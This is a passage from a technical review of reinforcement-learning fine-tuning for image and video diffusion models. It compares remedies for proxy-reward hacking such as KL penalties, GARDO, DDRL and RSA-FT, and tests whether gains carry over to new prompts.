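| None (untuned) | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
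| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |

The penalty prevented almost all of the fall in DeQA and lowered the reward by at most one point. In the PickScore run, it lowered PickScore only from 23.41 to 23.31, and different seeds no longer produced nearly identical pictures.

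Liu and colleagues compared learning curves and concluded that adding the penalty is not equivalent to stopping an unpenalised model early. Final scores alone would not be enough to tell, because the unpenalised model may have reached 0.95 long before the run ended, with less damage. They found that with a suitable penalty, the model reached the same reward and kept its image quality, but needed longer training. They also report that some prompts still showed reward hacking.

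He and colleagues measured how much the delay lowered the reward by comparing models after the same number of steps. After 2,000 steps on GenEval, a model with $\beta=0.01$ scored 0.81 and an unpenalised one scored 0.95. After 600 steps on text, the scores were 0.86 and 0.93. They reported a loss of over ten points of proxy reward, which is right for GenEval, where the gap is 14 points, but too high for text, where it is 7.

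Their result doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues', since the penalised model might have caught up later. The two values of $\beta$ also aren't directly comparable, because He and colleagues' penalised run doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If that standard deviation were 0.25, a $\beta$ of 0.04 with the division would be equivalent to 0.01 without it.

Quality can still fall with more training, though. When He and colleagues trained with DiffusionNFT and $\beta=0.04$, the penalty slowed the decline but did not stop it. Between 400 and 1,200 steps, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, but HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and the aesthetic score fell from 4.87 to 4.55, compared with 5.07 for the untuned model. Diversity had already dropped from 21.8 before training to 13.9 at 400 steps.

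### Penalising only suspicious images

He and colleagues offer two explanations for the slow learning. The penalty applies to every image, including those the proxy reward scores correctly. And because the reference model never improves, the penalty increasingly opposes the reward as the tuned model gets better. Their method, GARDO (gated and adaptive regularisation with diversity-aware optimisation), addresses both problems.

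GARDO looks for images that the proxy reward $\tilde R$ ranks much higher than two other reward models, $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$, do:

$$U(x)=w\big(\tilde R(x)\big)-\frac{w\big(\hat R_1(x)\big)+w\big(\hat R_2(x)\big)}{2}$$

Here $w$ is the share of images in the batch that $x$ beats on a given score. Using shares makes scores with different scales comparable. The two auxiliary models are the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

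Suppose a picture of a shop sign scores higher than 90% of the batch on text accuracy, but higher than only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. Its $U$ is the first figure minus the average of the other two, $0.90-0.25=0.65$, which makes it a likely exploit. A picture that scores higher than 90% of the batch on all three has a $U$ of zero. GARDO applies the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the highest $U$ and trains the rest on the reward alone. This share can grow or shrink as the average $U$ changes, but it stayed around 10% in He and colleagues' experiments.

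The gate ranks images against each other, so it selects about a tenth of them regardless of how many are hacked. It also misses any exploit that both the reward model and the auxiliary models overrate. In Hong and colleagues' test on pairs of clean and flawed images, the aesthetic predictor scored the flawed image higher more than half the time, so GARDO is unlikely to catch distorted objects reliably.

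GARDO replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the divergence between them exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest, so that the reference doesn't hold training back. This removes the fixed limit on how far the model can drift. If the penalty applied to every image and training reached its optimum between resets, $n$ rounds would multiply an image's original probability by $e^{n\tilde R/\beta}$, up to rescaling. Twenty rounds at $\beta=0.04$ would then have the same target as one round at $\beta=0.002$. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum, but resets still weaken the penalty's ability to keep the model close to the base model.

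*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also adds an adaptive KL penalty to DiffusionNFT and reports fewer plain white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

GARDO's third change encourages variety. For each image, the program finds the most similar other image in the group, using DINOv3 vectors, and computes the distance $d$ between them. If the image's advantage is positive, the program multiplies it by $d$:

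$$A^{\mathrm{shaped}}=\begin{cases}A\,d & \text{if } A>0\\ A & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If two images both have an advantage of 1, but one has a near-duplicate at distance 0.05 and the other's closest match is at 0.30, the more distinctive image is reinforced six times as strongly. A smeared image with a negative advantage gets no benefit from being unusual.

In this step, the published formula shrinks most positive advantages, because images for one prompt are only about 0.2 apart on average, and leaves the negative ones at full size. Unusual good images therefore gain only relative to other good images, although He and colleagues describe the step as amplifying the advantage of diverse images.

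He and colleagues also recommend dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, though this change alone recovered little of the lost quality. The published pseudocode for GARDO still refers to the formula with the division, so anyone reproducing the method should check which version the code uses.

The table compares the runs after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval.

| Model | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
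|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised model's reward and avoided about 86% of that model's drop in HPSv3 score. The diversity step raised HPSv3 as well as diversity. GARDO still scored slightly below the untuned model on HPSv3 and PickScore, while the plain KL run scored above the untuned model on both.

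He and colleagues also report the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen metrics, but GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalise. They are therefore not held out, and PickScore and HPSv3 are better evidence.

The main gap in the comparison is that the plain KL run stopped at 0.81, so we don't know what its images would have looked like at 0.95. The DiffusionNFT experiments come closer to answering this and favour GARDO more clearly. After 400 steps, GARDO had a GenEval score of 0.95 and an HPSv3 score of 12.17, while the penalised run reached only 0.90 and 10.04 after 1,200 steps. But GARDO's diversity in that experiment was 14.57, a third below the untuned model's, so the diversity step did not prevent the loss of diversity there.

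GARDO's protection also weakened slowly in the text experiment. At 600 steps, the model trained with GARDO had a text accuracy of 0.92 and an HPSv3 score of 9.75, just above the untuned model's. By 1,400 steps, text accuracy had risen to 0.96, but HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51 and GenEval to 0.60, both below their starting values.

GARDO's auxiliary models are light, so they add little computation for images. He et al. consider the dependence on these models GARDO's main limitation and leave open whether the method would scale to video.

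### Anchoring the model to data

GARDO still relies on the reference model's predictions. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that these predictions are least reliable when they are most needed. The KL penalty compares the tuned and reference models on noisy images that the tuned model generated. As training moves those images away from anything the reference model learned from, its predictions become a less reliable guide. Small differences between the models at each step can also add up to a large shift by the end.

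To test this, they trained Cosmos2.5, a video model, with a large $\beta$ of 0.1. The divergence levelled off midway through training, but noise textures still appeared in the later videos.

Their alternative, data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), measures the divergence in the other direction, on examples from a dataset:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right]$$

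This is the forward KL divergence, and with suitable weights for the noise levels, minimising it is equivalent to ordinary pre-training. Each update therefore combines two familiar losses:

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\|^2-A\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

The first term is the pre-training loss on a noised dataset example, $\tilde x_t$. The second is the policy-gradient term for samples generated from the same prompt, where $A$ is the usual advantage divided by $\beta$.

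DDRL's forward KL penalty should protect diversity better than the usual KL penalty, which can stay small even when a model loses most of its variety. The forward penalty becomes infinite if the model can no longer produce something in the dataset. But it only weakly discourages images unlike anything in the dataset. If they made up half of a model's output, the penalty would be only $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

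In their theory, Ye and colleagues cap the reward by passing it through the function $-e^{-x}$, which stays below zero however high the reward gets. They prove that the best model's distribution is then proportional to $p_{\mathrm{data}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so it cannot produce an image that has zero probability under the data distribution.

However, the practical algorithm leaves out this function to keep its reward scale comparable with those of other methods. This omission matters in principle. Suppose every image in the dataset has a reward of 0 and a strange image outside it has a reward of 1. If a model generates the strange image a fraction $q$ of the time, then with $\beta=0.1$ the simplified objective is $10q+\log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=0.9$. The proof therefore can't explain why the practical algorithm resists hacking, so the evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

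Those experiments covered eight settings, combining two sizes of Cosmos2.5, two reward models, and generation from either text or a starting image. In double-blind votes, people preferred DDRL's videos to those of the untuned model, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO in all eight settings. The table shows results for the smaller model, trained to generate video from text with the VideoAlign reward. DDRL's lead is its share of votes minus the other model's, in percentage points.

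| Model | Reward | DDRL's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.408 | 22.9 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 10.5 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – |

DanceGRPO had the highest reward, but people preferred DDRL's videos. In a separate comparison with the untuned model, DDRL won 32% of votes and lost 16%, and the rest were ties. Voters preferred the untuned model to both rival methods.

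The full results are more favourable to DanceGRPO than that comparison suggests. In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO trailed DDRL by less than the untuned model did, so it probably improved the videos somewhat. There is stronger evidence that DDRL outperforms DanceGRPO than that DanceGRPO does harm.

DDRL mainly requires a suitable dataset. If the original training data are unavailable, the developer can generate examples with the untuned model before training, but those examples also carry its flaws into the new model. DDRL doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory during training, and it uses about half as many network evaluations as Flow-GRPO. According to NVIDIA's project page for DDRL, starting directly from a pre-trained model gave rewards comparable to fine-tuning on good examples first, so DDRL might replace that stage.

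Most of the evidence concerns video, but Ye and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text in images and found that existing methods oversimplified the images. *SHIFT* (2026), a method for improving motion in generated video, also uses forward KL with a data anchor.

### Smoothing the reward function

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking under reward-gradient methods, such as ReFL and DRaFT, to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They measure how vulnerable a reward model is by how far a small change $\delta$ could lower its score:

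$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x)-\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}r(x+\delta)\right]$$

For a high-scoring image, $S$ is small if nearby images score about as well and large if they score much lower.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked this sharpness. It correlated with PickScore at −0.80 and with ImageReward at −0.67. These correlations fit their explanation, but quantities that change steadily during training often correlate without one causing the other.

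Their method, RSA-FT, trains on the lowest score near each image instead of the score of the image itself. Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so the program takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r(x)}{\|\nabla_x r(x)\|}$$

The program also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, generates the image again, applies $\delta$, and computes the reward gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights. The reward model needs no retraining.

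The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench prompts. AlignProp is a reward-gradient method that backpropagates through a random number of the final denoising steps.

| Model | HPSv2.1 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 20.98 | −0.033 |
| AlignProp + RSA-FT | 29.59 | 21.51 | 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 | 21.57 | 0.536 |
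| ReFL + RSA-FT | 31.67 | 21.70 | 0.671 |

RSA-FT improved every score for both methods. But AlignProp alone had barely raised its training reward and had lowered PickScore by only 0.04, so there was little hacking to prevent. Much of RSA-FT's benefit there seems to come from more effective optimisation. On Stable Diffusion 3, ReFL alone lowered PickScore from 22.45 to 22.38, and adding RSA-FT raised it to 22.51, a small improvement.

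Kim and Sim say the human evaluation, with only 17 participants, was too small for definite conclusions. Smoothing also doesn't reliably keep the model close to its starting point. Kim and Sim measured the distance between the tuned and untuned models' images with FID, which compares the statistics of two image collections. Adding RSA-FT reduced FID from 76 to 49 for ReFL but raised it from 89 to 93 for DRTune, another reward-gradient method.

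Each update requires a second round of generation and backpropagation, which roughly doubles the compute needed. Kim and Sim tested RSA-FT only with reward-gradient methods, which can't use counting or text rewards. Smoothing should also do little to correct a reward model's broad preferences. If HPS scores vivid colours highly across a wide range of images, there is no narrow spike in the reward to remove.

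### Changing the comparison or the denoising stage

*Pref-GRPO* targets the illusory advantages that arise when GRPO magnifies tiny differences between scores. A preference model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For 24 images, this takes 276 comparisons instead of 24 separate scores. He and colleagues object to the extra computation and note that the method works only with preference models.

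Pairwise comparison helps only if judging two images together is more accurate than subtracting their separate scores, or if the winner of a near-tie varies enough for the errors to cancel out. Suppose four images are almost equally good, but the preference model always ranks them in the same order. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which GRPO's normalisation turns into exactly the same advantages as the nearly identical scores in the earlier example.

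*DiffusionART* (2026) used pairwise feedback to train a video model that performed nearly as well as one trained with numerical scores. Generating two videos per prompt instead of eight reduced the compute for 400 steps from 883 to 261 GPU hours, with little effect on performance. But the evaluation used the same kind of reward as the training, so the results do not show whether pairwise feedback prevents reward hacking.

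Sun and colleagues instead reshape the advantages with a super-linear rule that gives large advantages more weight relative to small ones. Yan and colleagues use the reward only in the middle denoising steps, so the developer has to choose where each stage begins and ends. Their late-stage objective also pulls images towards the untuned model's output, so any fault in that model's fine detail is likely to remain.

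### Adding a penalty for distorted objects

None of these methods tells the model what a properly formed hand or tennis racket looks like. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to supply that information. They started with about 200 generated images, some clean and some with visible flaws, and used an automatic procedure to refine an instruction for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The instruction asks whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no":

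$$r=\frac{p_{\mathrm{no}}}{p_{\mathrm{yes}}+p_{\mathrm{no}}}$$

On their 202 test pairs, ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 cases and the flawed one higher in 39, with two ties. Its accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward, the best existing model they tested. For the bird above the scissors, ArtifactReward gave the clean image 0.84 and the flawed one 0.48, whereas HPS had scored the flawed one higher.

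Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to several existing rewards when training the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro. The table shows scores on the WISE benchmark with and without ArtifactReward.

| Original reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 |
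| ORM | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.32 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 |

Realism improved in every case. Aesthetic quality fell only where HPS was part of the reward, probably because the new term counteracted the vivid, over-saturated style that HPS encourages. That loss would probably be acceptable for product photographs but might not be for fantasy posters.

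Janus-Pro is autoregressive, so the size of the effect in a diffusion model is unknown. ArtifactReward adds a pass through a 7-billion-parameter model for every training image. It is also a proxy reward, so a generator could eventually learn to produce flaws that ArtifactReward doesn't detect.

### Choosing a remedy

For most policy-gradient training, a KL penalty is the best starting point because it is simple and, in Liu and colleagues' results, can preserve image quality with almost no loss of final reward. If the penalised run is too slow, GARDO is the best-tested way to speed it up on images. For a team with a good dataset, DDRL has the strongest evidence from human evaluations, though mainly for video. Any of these methods also needs a separate reward that penalises distorted objects, because a model can produce them while staying close to the base model.

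| Remedy | When to use it | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Short runs with frequent checks | Any reward that later training would add | Held-out scores fall before the target reward is reached |
| KL penalty | Most policy-gradient training | Longer training and an extra network pass per step | The reward stalls, or noise appears while the divergence stays steady |
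| GARDO | When a plain KL penalty is too slow | Two auxiliary reward models and an image encoder | Held-out scores slip during long runs, or flaws appear that the auxiliary models overrate |
| DDRL | When good training data are available, especially for video | A real or synthetic dataset | Images copy the dataset's flaws, or strange images appear despite a low loss on the data |
| RSA-FT | Training with reward gradients | Roughly twice the computation per update | Broad biases remain, such as over-saturated colours |
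| Pairwise comparison | Preference rewards with many near-ties | Up to 276 comparisons for 24 images | The same superficial feature keeps winning |
| Different objectives by denoising stage | When late steps exaggerate fine detail | Extra objectives and stage boundaries to tune | Faults in the base model's fine detail persist |
| ArtifactReward | When objects or bodies look distorted | About 200 labelled images and a large model to score every output | Images lose polish, or new flaws receive high scores |

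## Testing whether the gains reach new prompts

A team that has kept reward hacking under control still has to find out which prompts its model has improved on. Users will type prompts that were not in the training set, and some published runs trained on 45 prompts or fewer.

### Why a gain might stay local, and why it might spread

If a model is fine-tuned on a short list of prompts that all have the form "a painting of an [animal]", it can raise its reward by getting better at pictures of any kind, at paintings, or only at paintings of those particular animals. The training score can be the same in all three cases, and only testing the model on new prompts can distinguish them.

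The reward can also be less accurate on unfamiliar images. A detector that counts four apples correctly may miss some of eleven overlapping ones, so a correct picture of eleven receives a lower reward than it should.

A prompt on which every image fails teaches the model nothing directly, because equal scores give every image an advantage of zero. If a model satisfies a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ images contains at least one success is

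$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

With $p=0.01$ and groups of 24, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 21%. With $p=0.001$, it is about 2%. Graded rewards reduce the problem, since an image with nine of the ten requested objects earns 0.9 under the counting reward described earlier.

On the other side, all prompts share the same weights. Let $J_a$ be the average reward for prompt $a$. A small training step of size $\eta$ on that prompt moves the weights by $\eta\nabla J_a$, and the average reward for another prompt $b$ then changes by roughly

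$$\Delta J_b \approx \eta\,\nabla J_a\cdot\nabla J_b.$$

If the gradients for prompts $a$ and $b$ point in similar directions, training on $a$ also improves $b$. "A bear riding a bike" and "a dolphin riding a bike" need much the same change to the network, so their gradients should be similar. Training on $a$ can also make $b$ worse, which happens when the inner product of their gradients is negative. For example, a model that learns to count by drawing plain objects on empty backgrounds will probably get worse at landscapes.

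### DDPO's 45 animals

In an early experiment, Black and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts that combined 45 common animals with three activities (riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes). The reward measured how well LLaVA's description of the image matched the prompt. They then tried prompts with animals or activities not used in training, such as "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam". The tuned model followed these prompts better than the untuned one did.

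The evidence for this consists of sample pictures. The only measured gains on new prompts are the aesthetic ones mentioned at the start, which covered 38 new animals and 50 household objects. Those gains transfer more easily because the aesthetic predictor doesn't use the prompt, so a general shift towards artwork raises the score for almost anything. The ability to put an animal on a bike may not transfer as readily.

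The base model never satisfied the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", but the tuned model improved on it. Black and colleagues argue that this improvement could only have come from training on the other prompts, since the dolphin prompt alone would have given no reward signal.

They didn't test this by training on the dolphin prompt alone, and the argument is a little too strong. Their reward is a similarity score, so some failed pictures still score higher than others. But much of that variation is noise. Hu and colleagues generated 768 pairs of images that differed only in the last denoising step and looked identical. In many pairs the two scores differed by more than 0.01, while an entire fine-tuning run raised the average score by only 0.01 to 0.03. The dolphin prompt alone would therefore have given the model a very poor signal, and transfer from the other animals remains the best explanation.

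The drift towards cartoons described earlier probably spread to new prompts in the same way, since shared weights carry over unwanted changes as easily as wanted ones.

DPOK trained separate models, each on a single prompt such as "a green colored rabbit" or "a dog on the moon". This suits a study of the KL penalty, but it means no model could benefit from training on several prompts. The design may have contributed to the impression that reinforcement learning produces narrow gains. Black and colleagues trained a single model on four of DPOK's prompts, which shows that separate models weren't necessary.

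### From 400 prompts to 100,000

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *PRDP* that models generalised poorly because they were trained on small prompt sets, and that the sets were small because training was unstable. DPOK had shown promising results on about 200 prompts and DDPO on about 400. When Deng and colleagues trained DDPO on many more, training became unstable.

Their own method, proximal reward difference prediction, replaces the policy gradient with a regression. The program draws two images, $a$ and $b$, for one prompt and keeps their full denoising paths. For each path it computes

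$$s=\log\frac{p_\theta(\text{path}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{path}\mid c)},$$

which measures how much more likely the path has become than it was under the reference model. Training then minimises the squared error in

$$s_a-s_b=\frac{r_a-r_b}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the rewards are 0.30 and 0.28 and $\beta=0.1$. The right-hand side is 0.2, so the odds of $a$ against $b$ should rise by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22. This is the odds formula derived earlier, applied to denoising paths, so a model that gets every such difference right is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Without PPO-style clipping, the pictures soon turned into noise.

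PRDP also doesn't need DDPO's running average of each prompt's reward, which would have had very few rewards per prompt to average in the large run. Deng and colleagues drew 64 prompts per round for 1,000 rounds from a pool of more than 100,000, taken from the dataset behind HPSv2. With 64,000 draws, at least a third of the pool never came up and few prompts came up often.

They tested the result on 500 unseen prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of users' prompts and preferences, and on 800 from each of four categories: animation, concept art, painting and photo. They report better images on complex, unseen prompts and write that methods based on reinforcement learning "completely fail". But DDPO failed during the large-scale training itself, so it had no gains to test on new prompts. Its failure reflects that algorithm's instability and isn't evidence that gains are limited to the training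 prompts.

Deng and colleagues' scores on unseen prompts also come from the reward models used in training, so they show that gains in the proxy reward generalised, but not that gains in picture quality did. Their smaller experiment, on 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a [animal]", doesn't test generalisation, since they trained and evaluated on the same prompts. In that experiment, PRDP raised the HPSv2 score from 0.286 to 0.347, compared with 0.340 for DDPO.

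In the same year, Zhang and colleagues also moved to large prompt sets in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. Later GRPO-based methods also avoid the running average. Liu and colleagues used 20,000 training prompts for their text-rendering task.

### New words in a familiar sentence

Hu and colleagues tested B2-DiffuRL, their branching method, on three sentence patterns, using prompts left out of training. The table gives CLIPScore, which was also the training reward.

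| Pattern | What is new in the test prompts | Untuned | DDPO | B2-DiffuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and activity | Only the pairing | 0.3515 | 0.3698 | 0.3748 |
| Colour and fruit or vegetable | New pairings, vegetables, and the colours white and black | 0.3168 | 0.3175 | 0.3252 |
| Two objects and their relation | New objects, and relations such as "behind" | 0.2977 | 0.3134 | 0.3183 |

The animal prompts in the test differ little from those in training. Each animal appeared in training with one activity and in the test with the other two, so the model had been trained on both "a dolphin" and "playing chess", but not on the two together.

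The colour prompts are much harder, and DDPO's gain on them fell to 0.0007, compared with 0.0084 for B2-DiffuRL. Many of these prompts describe unlikely things, such as a white watermelon or a green orange, and learning to draw a purple plum may not help a model much with them. This is the closest these studies come to a gain that failed to reach new prompts, and it depended on the algorithm.

Results on the relation prompts look better, but CLIPScore may not measure spatial relations well. PickScore and HPSv2, which are also built on CLIP, scored near chance on position in the test described earlier. A picture of a hydrant and a motorcycle side by side might get a high CLIPScore for "hydrant behind motorcycle". In addition, two-thirds of the test prompts used relations the model had trained on, such as "on" and "under".

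Liu and colleagues were stricter about overlap, treating "a photo of A and B" and "a photo of B and A" as the same prompt and removing such variants of the test prompts from the training set. Memorised prompts therefore don't explain the rise in GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, although the test prompts still use the same templates as the training prompts.

In a separate run, they trained Flow-GRPO on 60 object classes and tested it on 20 others. How much of the gain survived can be written as

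$$\text{share kept}=\frac{S^{\text{new}}_{\text{tuned}}-S^{\text{new}}_{\text{base}}}{S^{\text{trained}}_{\text{tuned}}-S^{\text{trained}}_{\text{base}}},$$

where $S$ is the score on new or trained kinds of prompt. The table uses the main GenEval run for the denominator. Since that is a different run, the shares are approximate.

| Skill | Main run | 20 new classes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
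| Two objects | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.73 → 0.94 | 100% |
| Colours | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.97 | 91% |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.77 | 88% |
| Position | 0.24 → 0.99 | 0.26 → 0.84 | 77% |
| Counting | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.53 → 0.86 | 73% |
| Overall | 0.63 → 0.95 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 81% |

Fine-tuning had not used these classes, but the base model could already draw a single object from them 96% of the time. The fine-tuned model therefore had to apply a new skill to objects it could already draw, which is also what most users would want from it.

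Liu and colleagues tested text rendering on 1,000 prompts, but every training and test prompt asked for a sign with particular words on it. The model learned to spell new words on signs, but the test did not measure whether it could spell them on book covers or shop receipts.

### Counting past the training range

A prompt with more objects than those in training requires the model to extend what it has learned, rather than repeat the same arrangement with a different noun, as it can when the object is new. Liu and colleagues trained a model on prompts for two, three or four objects and tested it on prompts for five or six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, a large gain, but the model was still wrong more than half the time.

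He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one to nine objects and tested it on ten and eleven. Each tuned model trained for 2,000 steps. The percentages in brackets are the share of the gain kept.

| Model | One to nine (trained) | Ten | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 (62%) | 0.07 (46%) |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 (93%) | 0.15 (50%) |
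| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 (55%) | 0.15 (29%) |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 (76%) | 0.18 (35%) |

Every tuned model was more accurate than the untuned one on object counts that were not in its training. However, the unpenalised model's accuracy fell from about 75% on trained counts to less than 30% when the prompt asked for ten objects.

Comparing the runs with $\beta=0.01$ and with no penalty is more informative. Removing the penalty added 21 points on the trained counts, but only one point on ten and none on eleven, so the extra gain was almost entirely limited to the range used in training. With only one run of each, this could be chance, but it is the pattern one would expect from overfitting, which can't be detected from the training score alone.

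He et al. credit all three of GARDO's changes for its results here. But the lack of a universal penalty can't explain GARDO's lead over plain GRPO, which had no penalty at all. Encouraging diversity is a more plausible cause, though the counting test doesn't isolate its effect.

He and colleagues give no error bars for this table. Distinguishing 0.38 from 0.28 takes about 170 independent images per model, and distinguishing 0.18 from 0.15 takes about 1,200. The advantage on ten objects is probably real, but the one on eleven may not be.

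A developer who needs a model to draw large numbers of objects could begin training with small numbers and add larger ones as the model improves. An untuned model that gets ten objects right once in a hundred tries would learn slowly from an all-or-nothing reward, because it would rarely be rewarded. After training on smaller numbers, it succeeds 28% of the time, so a group of 24 images will almost always contain a success.

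### New templates and free-form prompts

Liu and colleagues also ran their GenEval-trained model on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark whose objects and relationships differ substantially from those in the training prompts.

| Skill | Untuned | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the plane | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
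| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

The gains are largest for the skills that the GenEval training emphasised most. Position made up the biggest share of the training prompts, and the score for two-dimensional position nearly doubled in this test. Scores for texture and non-spatial relations, which weren't part of the training, hardly changed. The positioning skill therefore carried over to new wording, but the model didn't gain a general ability to follow prompts.

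One result from He and colleagues suggests wider transfer. They trained their GARDO model on GenEval alone, yet its accuracy at rendering text rose from 0.58 to 0.68.

For free-form prompts, most of the evidence concerns preference rewards. Liu and colleagues' PickScore run, with a KL penalty, gained 1.59 points on the task's own test prompts and 1.19 on DrawBench, a separate benchmark of varied prompts, where it kept about 75% of its gain. The ImageReward score, which was not used in that run, rose from 0.87 to 1.28. The blind votes that Ban and colleagues collected from Arena's users, described earlier, also suggest that the gains reach new prompts.

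These studies have no equivalent test for checkable skills. Liu and colleagues ran their GenEval-trained model on DrawBench, but used it to measure image quality and preference. None of the studies tested whether a model that learned to count from prompts like "a photo of four giraffes" still draws the right number of objects when the number appears in the middle of a long description.

### A test in four tiers

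A developer can cover these cases by writing four sets of test prompts before training begins. Each of the first three rows below changes one thing about a training prompt, so the developer can trace a drop in the score to that change. The example assumes training on prompts such as "a photo of four apples", with counts up to six.

| Tier | Example | If the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| New words | "a photo of four kettles" | The skill depends on the trained objects |
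| New template | "four apples lie on a kitchen table" | The skill depends on the wording |
| Larger count | "a photo of nine apples" | The model learned particular numbers |
| Free-form prompts | "my grandmother's kitchen at dawn, four pears on the sill, in watercolour" | The skill doesn't survive ordinary use |

For each tier, the developer scores the untuned and tuned models on the same prompts and seeds and computes the share of the gain kept. This share is unreliable when the starting score is high, since an untuned model at 0.87 can gain at most 0.13. Every tier also needs a held-out metric, because reward hacking can carry over to new prompts along with the gains. In the larger-count tier, the developer should also count the objects in a sample of images by eye, in case the detector miscounts crowded scenes. For goals that don't involve numbers, another quantity, such as the length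 of the text on a sign, can replace the count.

Applied to the published experiments, the test leaves many gaps.

| Study | New words | New template | Larger count | Free-form prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Gains on new animals, objects and activities | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Deng and colleagues | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested | Gains reported on the training rewards |
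| Hu and colleagues | Gains, though almost none for DDPO on colours | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | About 81% of the gain kept | Gains on six of seven skills | 0.13 → 0.48 | About 75% of the PickScore gain kept |
| He and colleagues | Not tested separately | Better text after GenEval training | 29% to 93% of the gain kept | Quality and preference scores only |

Gains from reinforcement learning usually carry over to prompts with new words, often almost in full, so the claim that it "struggles to generalise" is mostly wrong for these prompts. The claim is half right for larger counts, where every model improved but none became reliable. The evidence for new templates is favourable but comes mainly from a single model. Preference gains carry over well to free-form prompts, but transfer to these prompts remains untested for counting, position and spelling, the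 skills that reinforcement learning has improved most.

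## Reusing the gains on another model or sampler

Lee and Ye wrote that improvements often fail to generalise, meaning across models rather than across prompts. This matters to anyone who has tuned one model and wants the same improvement in a newer model, in a faster version of the old one, or at a different guidance setting.

Papers make two different claims about reusing gains. One is that a training method also works on another base model. The other is that a developer can move the gains from a finished run to another model without more training. Evidence for the first claim is common, and readers can easily mistake it for evidence of the second.

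### Repeating a method

*Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes a "Transfer Study" of AdaScope, a method that applies reinforcement learning only between the denoising step where the layout settles and the step where the reward stops rising. The paper reports that AdaScope outperforms rival methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, though its results on SDXL are less impressive. Each model was trained separately, so no gains were transferred between them. He and colleagues likewise show GARDO's versatility by running it again on FLUX.1 Dev.

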